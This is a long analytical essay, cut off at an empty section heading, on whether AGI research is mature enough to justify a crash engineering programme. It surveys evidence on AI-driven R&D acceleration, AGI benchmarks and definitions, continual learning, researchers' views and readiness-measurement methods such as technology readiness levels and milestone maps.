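Companies already use AI in much of their research. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at under 1% in February and 26% in August. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The index does not weight tasks by importance, so a laboratory could automate a quarter of its tasks without automating any of the decisions that determine whether it succeeds.

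METR therefore investigated whether the company was actually making faster progress. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main estimate, which is that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

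These are the most direct findings so far on whether AI speeds up the production of better AI, but others cannot check them properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the result convincing but concedes that the acceleration is clear only with the unreleased models. With the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump and no lasting change in speed.

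Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If this were accurate and applied to all the company's work, progress should have risen far more than twofold. METR (2026) criticised this kind of evidence in an earlier review of Anthropic's claims. It objected to the small sample and wording of an Anthropic survey, and pointed out that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work.

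Amdahl's law, which METR researcher Thomas Kwa discusses in connection with programming, could also explain much of the difference. If coding took half of a team's time and the other half was a strict bottleneck, instant coding could at most double the team's output. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either the rest of their work was not a strict bottleneck or many of the extra lines were worth less than the old ones, and probably both are true to some extent.

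Some critics think that money explains the acceleration better than AI does. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, mentions the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its capabilities. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only an acceleration in training computation, because a company can also spend more on experiments and on running AI agents. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If those agents speed up research, companies are buying research labour when they buy chips to run them, and AI has become more capital-intensive in the way that Levin and Maas thought would signal a runway.

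How much it buys depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. They multiply three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability)

If the product is greater than 1, progress can keep accelerating even when the number of people and the amount of computation stay the same. The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is estimated at 1. Epoch's data imply that a 1% rise in efficiency raises the capability index by about 0.065 points, so the last quantity, the effect of efficiency on the index, is 6.5 in the units used here. The product therefore exceeds 1 if each additional point on the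 index makes research more productive by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point has recently added about 9%. That would put the loop at roughly 60% of the strength it needs, though they think it is getting stronger. Naam (2026) used their model in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* but put the loop at only a fifth to a tenth of the necessary strength. He relied more on OpenAI's data about actual research, where people still had to step in on fairly short tasks. They disagree mostly about how much useful research an improved model adds. Self-reports probably overstate this, while a count of experiments could understate it if the experiments are getting better.

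Money can buy insight before the loop reaches that threshold. At 60% strength, a 1% gain in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Each improvement a sponsor pays for is therefore worth two and a half times as much as it would be without the feedback. At Naam's lower estimates, the total is between 1.1% and 1.25%, which would hardly change a government's decision.

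*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. We therefore can't tell from METR's twofold estimate whether the loop is self-amplifying.

The greater uncertainty is about which kind of capability the loop improves. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to optimise algorithms from the broad ability to do economically valuable work. They also consider what happens if AI improves only part of the development process. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal computation. If AI nearly eliminates the computation needed for one, the total falls by about half and then stops falling until somebody improves the other. AI will probably help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making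 existing models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as finding a better basic design.

Much of METR's evidence comes from well-specified tasks with clear answers, but AGI by definition must also handle tasks that lack them. If skill at the first kind carries over to the second, spending on automated research could shorten the remaining work considerably. If it doesn't, a sponsor could buy very rapid progress in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research, and still have to wait for the slow experiments needed to train a system on work that nobody can check quickly.

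## Are the remaining problems written down?

Levin and Maas's first signal of a runway is a list of separate problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI. To serve as a roadmap, the list needs a test for each problem and some reason to think the list is complete. Planners would also need to know which problems depend on which, because that determines how much work can happen at once. Scientists at Los Alamos ran into a hidden dependency in 1944, when they could not find out whether the plutonium gun would work until reactors had produced enough plutonium to measure.

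The 1942 plan for the atomic bomb left out implosion, but physicists had good reason to think that enough uranium-235, brought together fast enough, would explode. Nobody has published a list of the remaining problems for AGI with a comparable argument that the list is complete. Researchers have written down mostly tests that an AGI should pass.

### Intelligence in ten parts

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The definition leaves out specialised professional skills, so it requires less than performance across all cognitive tasks. It covers ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built by analysing a century of mental test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. Graders try a model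 on tasks like those in human tests and give it credit for the ones it can do.

| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
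| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 loses the most points on long-term memory storage. A typical task is to format a balance sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier in the week. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website, so the newest official score was for a system already a year old.

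*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the absence of another. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of the scores is zero. If GPT-5 earned a single point for memory storage, its ordinary average would rise to 58% and its geometric mean to 49%. Neither average shows a sponsor how much work remains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a model could score 90% and still have crippling amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

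A low score also doesn't show what needs fixing. Adam Khoja, a co-author, makes this point with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes. The best models score 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words than when given the picture. Their low scores on this reasoning test are therefore largely due to poor visual perception, and a team set up to improve reasoning because of those scores would be working on the wrong problem.

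In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and the journalist Laura Hiscott (2025) then asked whether closing each gap needed ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of the transformer. They concluded that only memory storage needed a breakthrough and that nothing needed a paradigm shift. If they are right, ordinary work could recover up to 33 of the 43 points that GPT-5 was missing. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When AI Frontiers reposted the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

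Khoja and Hiscott's sorting is better supported for some problems than for others. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8% fifteen months later, against a human average of 88.9%, so it was reasonable to expect that more of the same work would close the gap. But on IntPhys 2, where a model has to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best systems barely beat chance. Khoja and Hiscott still put this problem under ordinary engineering, arguing that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. That may be true, but it doesn't identify a way to work on the problem. They acknowledge that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued for more fundamental advances in this area.

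Google DeepMind's framework is further from a research plan. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) also divides intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on private tasks for each faculty and giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Evaluators would then calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

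Burnell and colleagues report no scores for real systems, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. Good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public hackathon to build them. Burnell and colleagues hope the framework will serve as a "practical roadmap", by which they mean a roadmap for evaluation. They describe what a system can do and leave out how it does it, so that the framework fits any design, but an engineer needs to know how.

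Both groups give some reason to think their abilities are necessary. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some tasks that most people can do. But they only hypothesise that their ten faculties capture everything important, and they say researchers still have to establish how each one affects real-world performance. The lists also divide the subject differently, with separate entries for mathematics and hearing in one and for metacognition and social cognition in the other. This matters little for measurement, but a sponsor who assigned a team to each entry would get two quite different projects.

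Neither list gives an order for solving the problems. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend on one another. Following a film, for example, takes hearing, vision and working memory. They don't say whether researchers could finish work on one ability while the others remained weak.

### What a perfect score left out

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how efficiently AI systems learn. The games come without instructions, so a player must explore, work out the rules, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models.

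In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differed because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it carries over from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and kept only the notes Astra chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness, 34 points above its best score with the standard one.

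In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described how much this mattered for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The like-for-like gain, from 7.8% to 62.7%, was still very large.

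ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. One could answer that people taking the test can use their own memory and don't have to rely on written notes. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its tools, but they admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it. So people can disagree about whether a system has passed even when the test has precise rules.

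ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI based on either score. With OpenAI's features, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines on this kind of efficiency. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it doesn't seem to have changed its standard after the fact. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a roadmap, because if test designers learn what to measure next by watching systems pass the last test, nobody could have written the full list of problems at the start.

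### OpenAI's dated plan

OpenAI has published dates for AI milestones but no list of the remaining problems. In an October 2025 company livestream, reported by The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI that could do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September 2026 that the company had met the first date by its own measurements. OpenAI defines an intern-level system as one that people direct and that can complete "well-defined research tasks", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

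The human direction and the term "well-defined" are both important qualifications. In the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as an execution layer around human researchers, who still decide what needs doing.

The 2028 goal is less definite. The automated researcher is supposed to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) under human supervision. OpenAI does not list the problems that separate it from the intern, or give a test that would show when the goal has been met. The closest it comes to a breakdown is Epoch AI's classification of AI research, which OpenAI used to sort its agents' work. It divides research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments,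 analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. That share probably understates their part in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also says that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The company has to automate much of that judgement to get from an intern to a researcher.

The plan, then, is to build a machine that could find the missing roadmap. This could work if automated researchers can turn vague difficulties into well-formulated problems, because a sponsor then wouldn't need to know in advance what is missing. The runway might begin before Levin and Maas's first signal appeared, and a government that waited for a published list of problems would notice too late. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AI that can do all of AI research by itself from AGI for a related reason: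 either might arrive first.

The danger is a circular dependency. Human researchers learn to choose good problems by seeing, over years, which choices worked. If a machine needs to learn the same way, and researchers don't know how to build that kind of learning, they will have to solve that problem before they can build an automated researcher. OpenAI also admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to AI that fully improves itself while remaining aligned, and it gives no date for solving this.

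### Continual learning

Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing old abilities, is the gap Khoja and Hiscott thought would need a breakthrough. It is also among the problems researchers name most often, so it should be one of the best formulated.

The classic difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Take a tiny model with two adjustable weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at zero. Task A is to make *a* + *b* equal 2, and ordinary training, which adjusts both weights equally, ends at *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Task B is to make *a* equal 0. Training on task B moves *a* back to 0 and leaves *b* at 1, so *a* + *b* is now 1 and the model can no longer do task A. Setting *a* = 0 and *b* = 2 would satisfy both tasks, and the model would have found that solution if the trainer had mixed examples of task A into the second round of training. Transformer's *Teaching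 AI to learn* notes that researchers first saw this forgetting in very small networks more than 35 years ago and that it is just as inevitable in modern language models.

Researchers no longer agree that the problem to solve is learning task B without forgetting task A. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) argues that this goal is unrealistic for language models, and redefines continual learning as "increasing competence as the world changes". *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in a neural network as changing the weights, but says that an agent built on a language model can instead learn through changes to the memories, skills and other information that the harness saves, while the weights stay fixed. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts methods by when, where and how the learning happens.

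How close continual learning looks to being solved depends on which definition is used. A model that keeps good notes about its work is a continual learner under the agent definition. Hendrycks and colleagues regard relying on ever longer inputs as a "capability contortion", a workaround that will fail when a task depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

Tests of continual learning have appeared only recently. *Continual Learning Bench* presents itself as the first difficult benchmark with expert-checked tasks. It covers six fields, including software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and strategic games. The tasks in each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, so a system should improve only if it remembers earlier tasks. The agents tested often read too much into their latest observations or failed to reuse what they had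 learned. Leaving past experience in the model's input worked better than using systems designed to manage memory, which suggests that this workaround is stronger than its critics expect.

*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces a rival test, ImprintBench, which checks whether a system has absorbed new information by requiring it to revise outdated beliefs, combine new facts with old ones and recognise what it does not know. A model could improve at a game over many rounds and still do badly on ImprintBench, so the two tests may favour different methods. *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, the report of a seminar of 23 researchers in Germany, also lists new benchmarks and better metrics among the field's main needs. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (October 2026) reported that nobody had yet examined whether agents that revise their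 own harness after each task count as continual learners. Such agents had improved on benchmarks that stay within one field, but in a varied stream of work, a change that helps with one task also affects every task that follows.

Researchers are trying many approaches, including updating weights during use, storing memories that the model can search, lengthening the input, redesigning the network and combining these methods. This is encouraging by Levin and Maas's signal of parallelism, but a sponsor can drop the weaker methods early only if there is a fair way to compare them. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that updating a model during use brings back the old problems of forgetting and instability. It still counts lifelong memory without full retraining among the central open problems.

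It is also doubtful that a separate team could solve continual learning on its own. A model that learns a company has a new chief executive should change its beliefs about who signs the contracts, and probably about the company's strategy, but not about where the head office is. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compares this to the frame problem, the old AI puzzle of working out what a change leaves unchanged. Choosing the right beliefs to update takes general knowledge and good reasoning as well as storage. A team could build and test the storage separately, but deciding what to store draws on most of the other abilities on both lists.

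Khoja and Hiscott may be right that a single breakthrough will be enough, but a government would have trouble writing a contract to fund it. The government would first have to choose between definitions, and the work is half done under some and barely begun under others.

### What researchers say is missing

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In March 2026 he said in a talk, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and expected it to be as large an improvement as the transformer was over the LSTM. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that larger language models will not lead to AGI, treats this as a retreat in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman's tone did change, but he said that a better architecture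 probably exists, not that AGI requires it. He could believe that and still think OpenAI knows how to build AGI.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called computing power the main bottleneck in an August 2025 interview with the Latent Space podcast. The same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that continual learning might come from "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". By February 2026 he was suggesting it might not be a barrier at all.

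Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has named memory as a missing capability and expects AGI to need one or two more major breakthroughs. Marcus overstates Hassabis's position by including him among those who have given up on scaling. In December 2025 Hassabis said that scaled-up versions of current systems would at least be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety of the AGI system".

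Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start his own company, thinks the gap is deeper. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* reports that in 2023 he named reliability as possibly the hardest challenge for deep learning. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A few days later he added that scaling would keep producing improvements, "but something important will continue to be missing". In March 2025 LeCun said of reaching human-level AI by scaling up language models, "This is just not going to happen." In September 2026 he told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were not a viable path to it.

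All these people have the conflict of interest that Weinberg described. Altman, Brockman and Amodei raise enormous sums to build larger systems, while Sutskever and LeCun have started companies that depend on new ideas.

A survey should be less affected by such interests. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published one in March 2025 in a panel report on the future of the field. About two thirds of the 475 respondents worked in universities and about a fifth in corporate research. Seventy-six percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

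Confidence in scaling was a minority view among those who answered, but people with very different views could have given the same answer. Khoja, who expects one ordinary breakthrough and AGI within a few years, could have answered "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks the field needs to start again. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" included training models to reason through reinforcement learning, which had been public for only a few months. A sponsor would learn more by asking each respondent which problems remain, what would count as solving them, and whether anyone has a promising method. If most of the answers matched, that would be good evidence of a roadmap.

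### Facts and definitions

Part of this disagreement is about what AGI means. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Sutskever dislikes the term and told Patel that "a human being is not an AGI", because people start with little knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest.

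A model that its developer retrains every month on records of its users' work might do most paid jobs better than people do, but need thousands of examples to learn a skill that a person learns from ten. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by ARC Prize's. Altman and Sutskever could agree on everything it can do and how to build it, and still disagree about whether a breakthrough was missing. A government would have to decide which definition it wanted a machine to meet before asking whether the theory was ready.

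Other parts of the dispute are factual, and experiments could settle them. If new models learn to recognise physically impossible events in videos without a change of method, then LeCun was wrong about that gap. If agents that rely on notes and long inputs keep improving over months of varied work, then memory storage did not need a breakthrough. If performance on these tests stays flat while everything else improves, Khoja and Hiscott's sorting will look too optimistic.

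Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, which is some evidence against Sutskever's claim about generalisation. He could reply that the comparison leaves out Astra's enormous amount of prior training, and his critics could answer that human players also have decades of experience. Outsiders cannot do much more to settle the question, because they do not know what OpenAI changed between its models.

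The argument is hard to settle partly because researchers don't agree on what the gap consists of. They often call it sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gets out of each example. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* calls this "a crude label for a complex tangle of capabilities", and asks whether learning to drive, settling into a new job, spotting the rule in a puzzle and finding the key trick in a proof are all the same skill. If they are, Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence about all four. Otherwise, it is evidence about only one, and a roadmap would need an entry for each of the others.

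## Can readiness be measured from outside?

A government that waits for researchers to agree on which problems remain may wait a long time. It could instead judge the state of the theory from information that outsiders can collect, such as test records, interviews with experts, publication databases, lists of past discoveries, or the time since the last major one. Researchers have used each of these, mostly for other purposes.

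### Technology readiness levels

NASA introduced technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how thoroughly engineers have tested a technology. Assessors use test records to choose a level based on how complete the tested object was and how closely the conditions resembled real use. The definitions below follow the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, and the robot example is invented.

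| Level | Definition | A robot that carries medicine around a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Researchers find that a program can learn the layout of a building |
| 2 | Concept formulated | An engineer proposes the robot |
| 3 | Proof of concept | The program works in a simple trial |
| 4 | Components validated in the laboratory | The sensors, motors and program each work |
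| 5 | Laboratory-scale validation | The parts work together in a mock corridor |
| 6 | Pilot-scale prototype in a relevant environment | A simplified robot works in an empty ward |
| 7 | Full-scale prototype in a relevant environment | A complete robot works in a busy ward |
| 8 | Completed system tested | The final model passes its tests |
| 9 | System in operation | Hospitals use it every day |

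The best evidence that the scale predicts anything comes from weapons programmes. *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, assessed 62 of them. GAO counted a technology as mature if it had worked in a realistic environment, roughly level 7. It then compared programmes that began development with only mature technologies to the rest.

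| | Began with mature technologies | Began with immature technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in development cost, weighted by programme cost | 2.6% | 32.3% |
| Growth in development cost, simple average | 7% | 56% |
| Average delay | under 1 month | over 20 months |

The Defense Department's own standard was one level lower, and programmes that met it had average cost growth of 8.4%. The previous year's edition of GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* put cost growth at 34.9% for programmes that started with immature technology. The result was therefore stable, though many of the same programmes were probably in both samples.

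GAO's comparison is observational, and only 16% of the programmes, about ten at most, began with mature technologies. Some of these may have been upgrades of existing weapons, whose costs are easier to estimate anyway. GAO also measured cost growth from each programme's first full estimate, and it says that managers have an incentive to estimate low to keep their funding. Part of the gap could therefore come from over-optimistic budgets.

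Even at face value, the figures show that immature technology makes projects late and expensive, not that it makes them fail. The atomic bomb cost about five times the estimate of December 1942, and Apollo cost nearly three times what Low's group expected. Both began with essential technologies far below level 6, so a government that required level 6 would not have started either project. The threshold for starting a runway must therefore be lower than GAO's threshold for ordinary weapons, but nobody has worked out how much lower.

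Recent American weapons programmes suggest that an engineering project should not start at the lowest levels of technology readiness. The Pentagon has a fast-track route meant to produce a prototype or a usable weapon within two to five years. GAO found in 2026 that 18 of 40 programmes had entered it with immature technologies since 2018. Many of these technologies were below readiness level 6 and some were below level 3, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). Seven of the eight programmes now on the route still have immature technologies, and GAO says that nine earlier entrants with several immature technologies made only limited progress in maturing them. In these small-scale cases of starting too early, funding a finished product did not get the missing technology developed on time.

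### From weapons to general intelligence

An AI method can be ready for a narrow task but far from ready for a broad one, a difficulty that rarely arises when the scale is applied to weapons. A robot vacuum cleaner is at level 9, but a robot that can do all the housework in an unfamiliar home is far lower. Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues at the European Commission therefore plotted readiness against generality. For each of a dozen AI technologies, including machine translation, speech recognition and self-driving cars, they described several degrees of generality and used published work to assign a readiness level to each degree. Outside specialists then reviewed the results. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, summarise the finding as high readiness only for narrow applications.

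On such a chart, AGI is the furthest point on the generality axis. A line that stayed nearly flat as tasks became broader would suggest that present methods could extend to much broader tasks, and a sudden drop would show roughly where they stop working. This is useful for following one technology over several years. But nobody has checked whether past charts predicted which technologies would spread to broader tasks, and separate charts for translation and driving do not combine into one for general intelligence.

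The readiness levels of the parts do not add up to the readiness of the whole, because the parts must also work together. Language models, search engines and robot arms are all in daily use, but nobody can connect them to make a system that can learn a new job in a month. GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* describes a separate scale, the integration readiness level, which rates the connection between two components from 0 to 9. At level 1 engineers have a high-level concept for joining them, at level 3 they have documented every detail of the interface, and at level 9 they have shown that the combination works in actual use. Another index combines the scores for the parts and the connections into a level for the whole system.

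If AGI consisted of ten abilities, as in both lists that researchers have published, there would be 45 possible pairs to assess. AI developers also do not usually build abilities as separate parts. Memory and reasoning in a neural network share many parameters, so there may be no interface between them to document. An assessment begins by listing the critical technologies in a design, and AGI has no agreed design. The scale would have worked better for the atomic bomb, because physicists knew in 1942 that they needed a certain amount of uranium-235 and a way to bring it together.

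Vasquez and colleagues try to automate such assessments. They give a written description of a project to several language models, each of which examines one aspect, such as the data, its legality or the learning method. The project gets the lowest level that any aspect allows, and another model can lower that level but not raise it. A system that joins a proven component to a new one gets the level of the new one. If a developer claims general ability but shows results in only one field, the project gets the level that the evidence supports for the general claim.

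These rules are sensible, but Vasquez and colleagues tested them on graduate theses, which have to describe their methods and limitations. Their system lowers a score only when the description contains evidence of a weakness, so a laboratory that publishes less could appear more ready. Scores also depend heavily on which requirements assessors include. Vasquez and colleagues mention a framework by Browne and colleagues that adds requirements such as governance and justified confidence. Under it, some commercial systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale were rated level 1.

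### Maps of milestones

Readiness levels describe what exists. In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone propose looking ahead by finding milestones on which many later ones depend. They call these milestones canaries, after the birds miners used to detect dangerous air.

In their method, the organisers first interview people from several disciplines about what each knows directly. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that he thinks machines lack. Neither has to say how to build AGI. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone, so "networks forget old tasks" becomes "a network can learn continually".

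Next, the experts meet and draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow more progress on B. They may draw separate maps first and then merge them, arguing over the differences and voting if they still disagree. Finally, they look for the canaries, which are milestones that have unusually many outgoing arrows or that lie on the only route to something important.

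For a trial, Cremer and Whittlestone used Cremer's interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from "high-level machine intelligence". The term meant matching an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks, which is a lower standard than AGI. Fourteen experts worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest in fields such as philosophy, neuroscience and animal cognition. Their answers produced 34 milestones, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception.

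Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, so the trial did not include the step in which experts argue about the map. They identified three canaries:

- Representations that separate a scene or sentence into reusable parts, so that a system can treat one part as a variable. They expected this to help with grammar, mathematics, forming concepts and flexible memory.
- Flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, recognise when it applies and reuse it. They expected it to help with continual learning and with revising old beliefs.
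- Positing unobservables, the ability to use ideas that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

The result depends heavily on who draws the map. In an earlier version, the 2020 workshop paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone used the same interviews but found only the first two. The number of outgoing arrows also depends on how finely people divide the milestones. In the 2020 map, flexible memory leads to five others, including continual learning and learning from changing data. If those two were treated as the same problem, it would lead to four. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording and say that several milestones may be duplicates.

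By late 2026 we can compare the canaries with what happened, but any verdict involves judgement because they came without tests. Language models now largely have the abilities in grammar and mathematics that were supposed to depend on the first canary. They write fluently, and models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Either models acquired the right kind of representation or they managed without it, and researchers still disagree about how far neural networks handle variables in the abstract way that Cremer and Whittlestone had in mind. Nobody could have used this canary as a warning, because there was no way to tell when it had been reached.

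AI systems have only partly achieved flexible memory. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term storage in 2025, and newer agents depend largely on notes and long inputs. But Cremer and Whittlestone seem to have been right when they predicted in their 2020 map that flexible memory would help a system act in environments with unclear rewards and slow feedback. The ARC-AGI-3 games are such environments, and GPT-6 Astra did much better at them when its software preserved more of its earlier reasoning.

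The evidence on unobservables is mixed. Astra can work out the hidden rules of a game, but the best systems in Khoja and Hiscott's 2025 review barely beat chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible.

A map with tests attached would be more useful, but it could still fail to show that the theory was ready for an engineering project. A system might get round a milestone that every expert considered necessary, as may have happened with the first canary. Cremer and Whittlestone concede that reaching a canary might also set off such rapid progress that the warning came too late. They also warn that a good map could speed up research by showing people what to work on. That risk is hard to avoid, because any map accurate enough to warn governments could also guide laboratories.

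### Patterns in publications

When researchers begin to share concepts and techniques, they should find it easier to work together. Luís Bettencourt, David Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur looked for this effect in 2009 by treating each author as a point and joining any two who had written a paper together. They studied eight fields: superstring theory, cosmic strings, cosmological inflation, carbon nanotubes, quantum computing, prions, the H5N1 influenza virus and cold fusion.

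In a new field, most authors belonged to small, separate groups. As the field developed, the groups joined up until one connected network contained most authors. This happened whether a field grew rapidly after one discovery, as with nanotubes, or slowly, as with quantum computing. The groups in cold fusion, which Bettencourt and colleagues included as an example of a scientific mistake, never joined up in the same way.

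The measure needs only a list of papers and their authors, so a government could apply it without a laboratory's cooperation. But it detects the formation of a field, which comes much earlier than readiness for an engineering project. Quantum computing researchers had formed a connected coauthorship network by 2009, and 15 years later engineers still had no large error-corrected machine. Superstring theorists had formed one too, though no experiment had confirmed their theory.

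Networks can also join up simply because people write papers in larger teams. In the simplest mathematical model, where links form at random, the share S of researchers in the largest group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−cS),

where c is the average number of collaborators each researcher has. If c is 0.9, no large group forms. If it is 1.5, the largest group contains 58% of researchers, and if it is 2, it contains 80%. A small change in how people share credit could therefore look like a field coming together.

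AI as a whole almost certainly passed this point decades ago. The measure might be more informative for a single open problem such as continual learning, but someone would first have to decide which papers are about that problem, and researchers still disagree on how to define it.

Researchers have also tried to estimate readiness directly with other bibliometric methods. According to Vasquez and colleagues, Dastoor and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to the numbers of publications, patents and grants for 31 technologies and used them to predict readiness levels. Jain and Kumar classified 136 technology trends as ones for companies to watch, prepare for or act on, with 84.9% accuracy. Vasquez and colleagues object that these methods give only a coarse estimate for a whole field. A count of papers also doesn't show whether the last necessary idea is among them.

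### Measuring disruption

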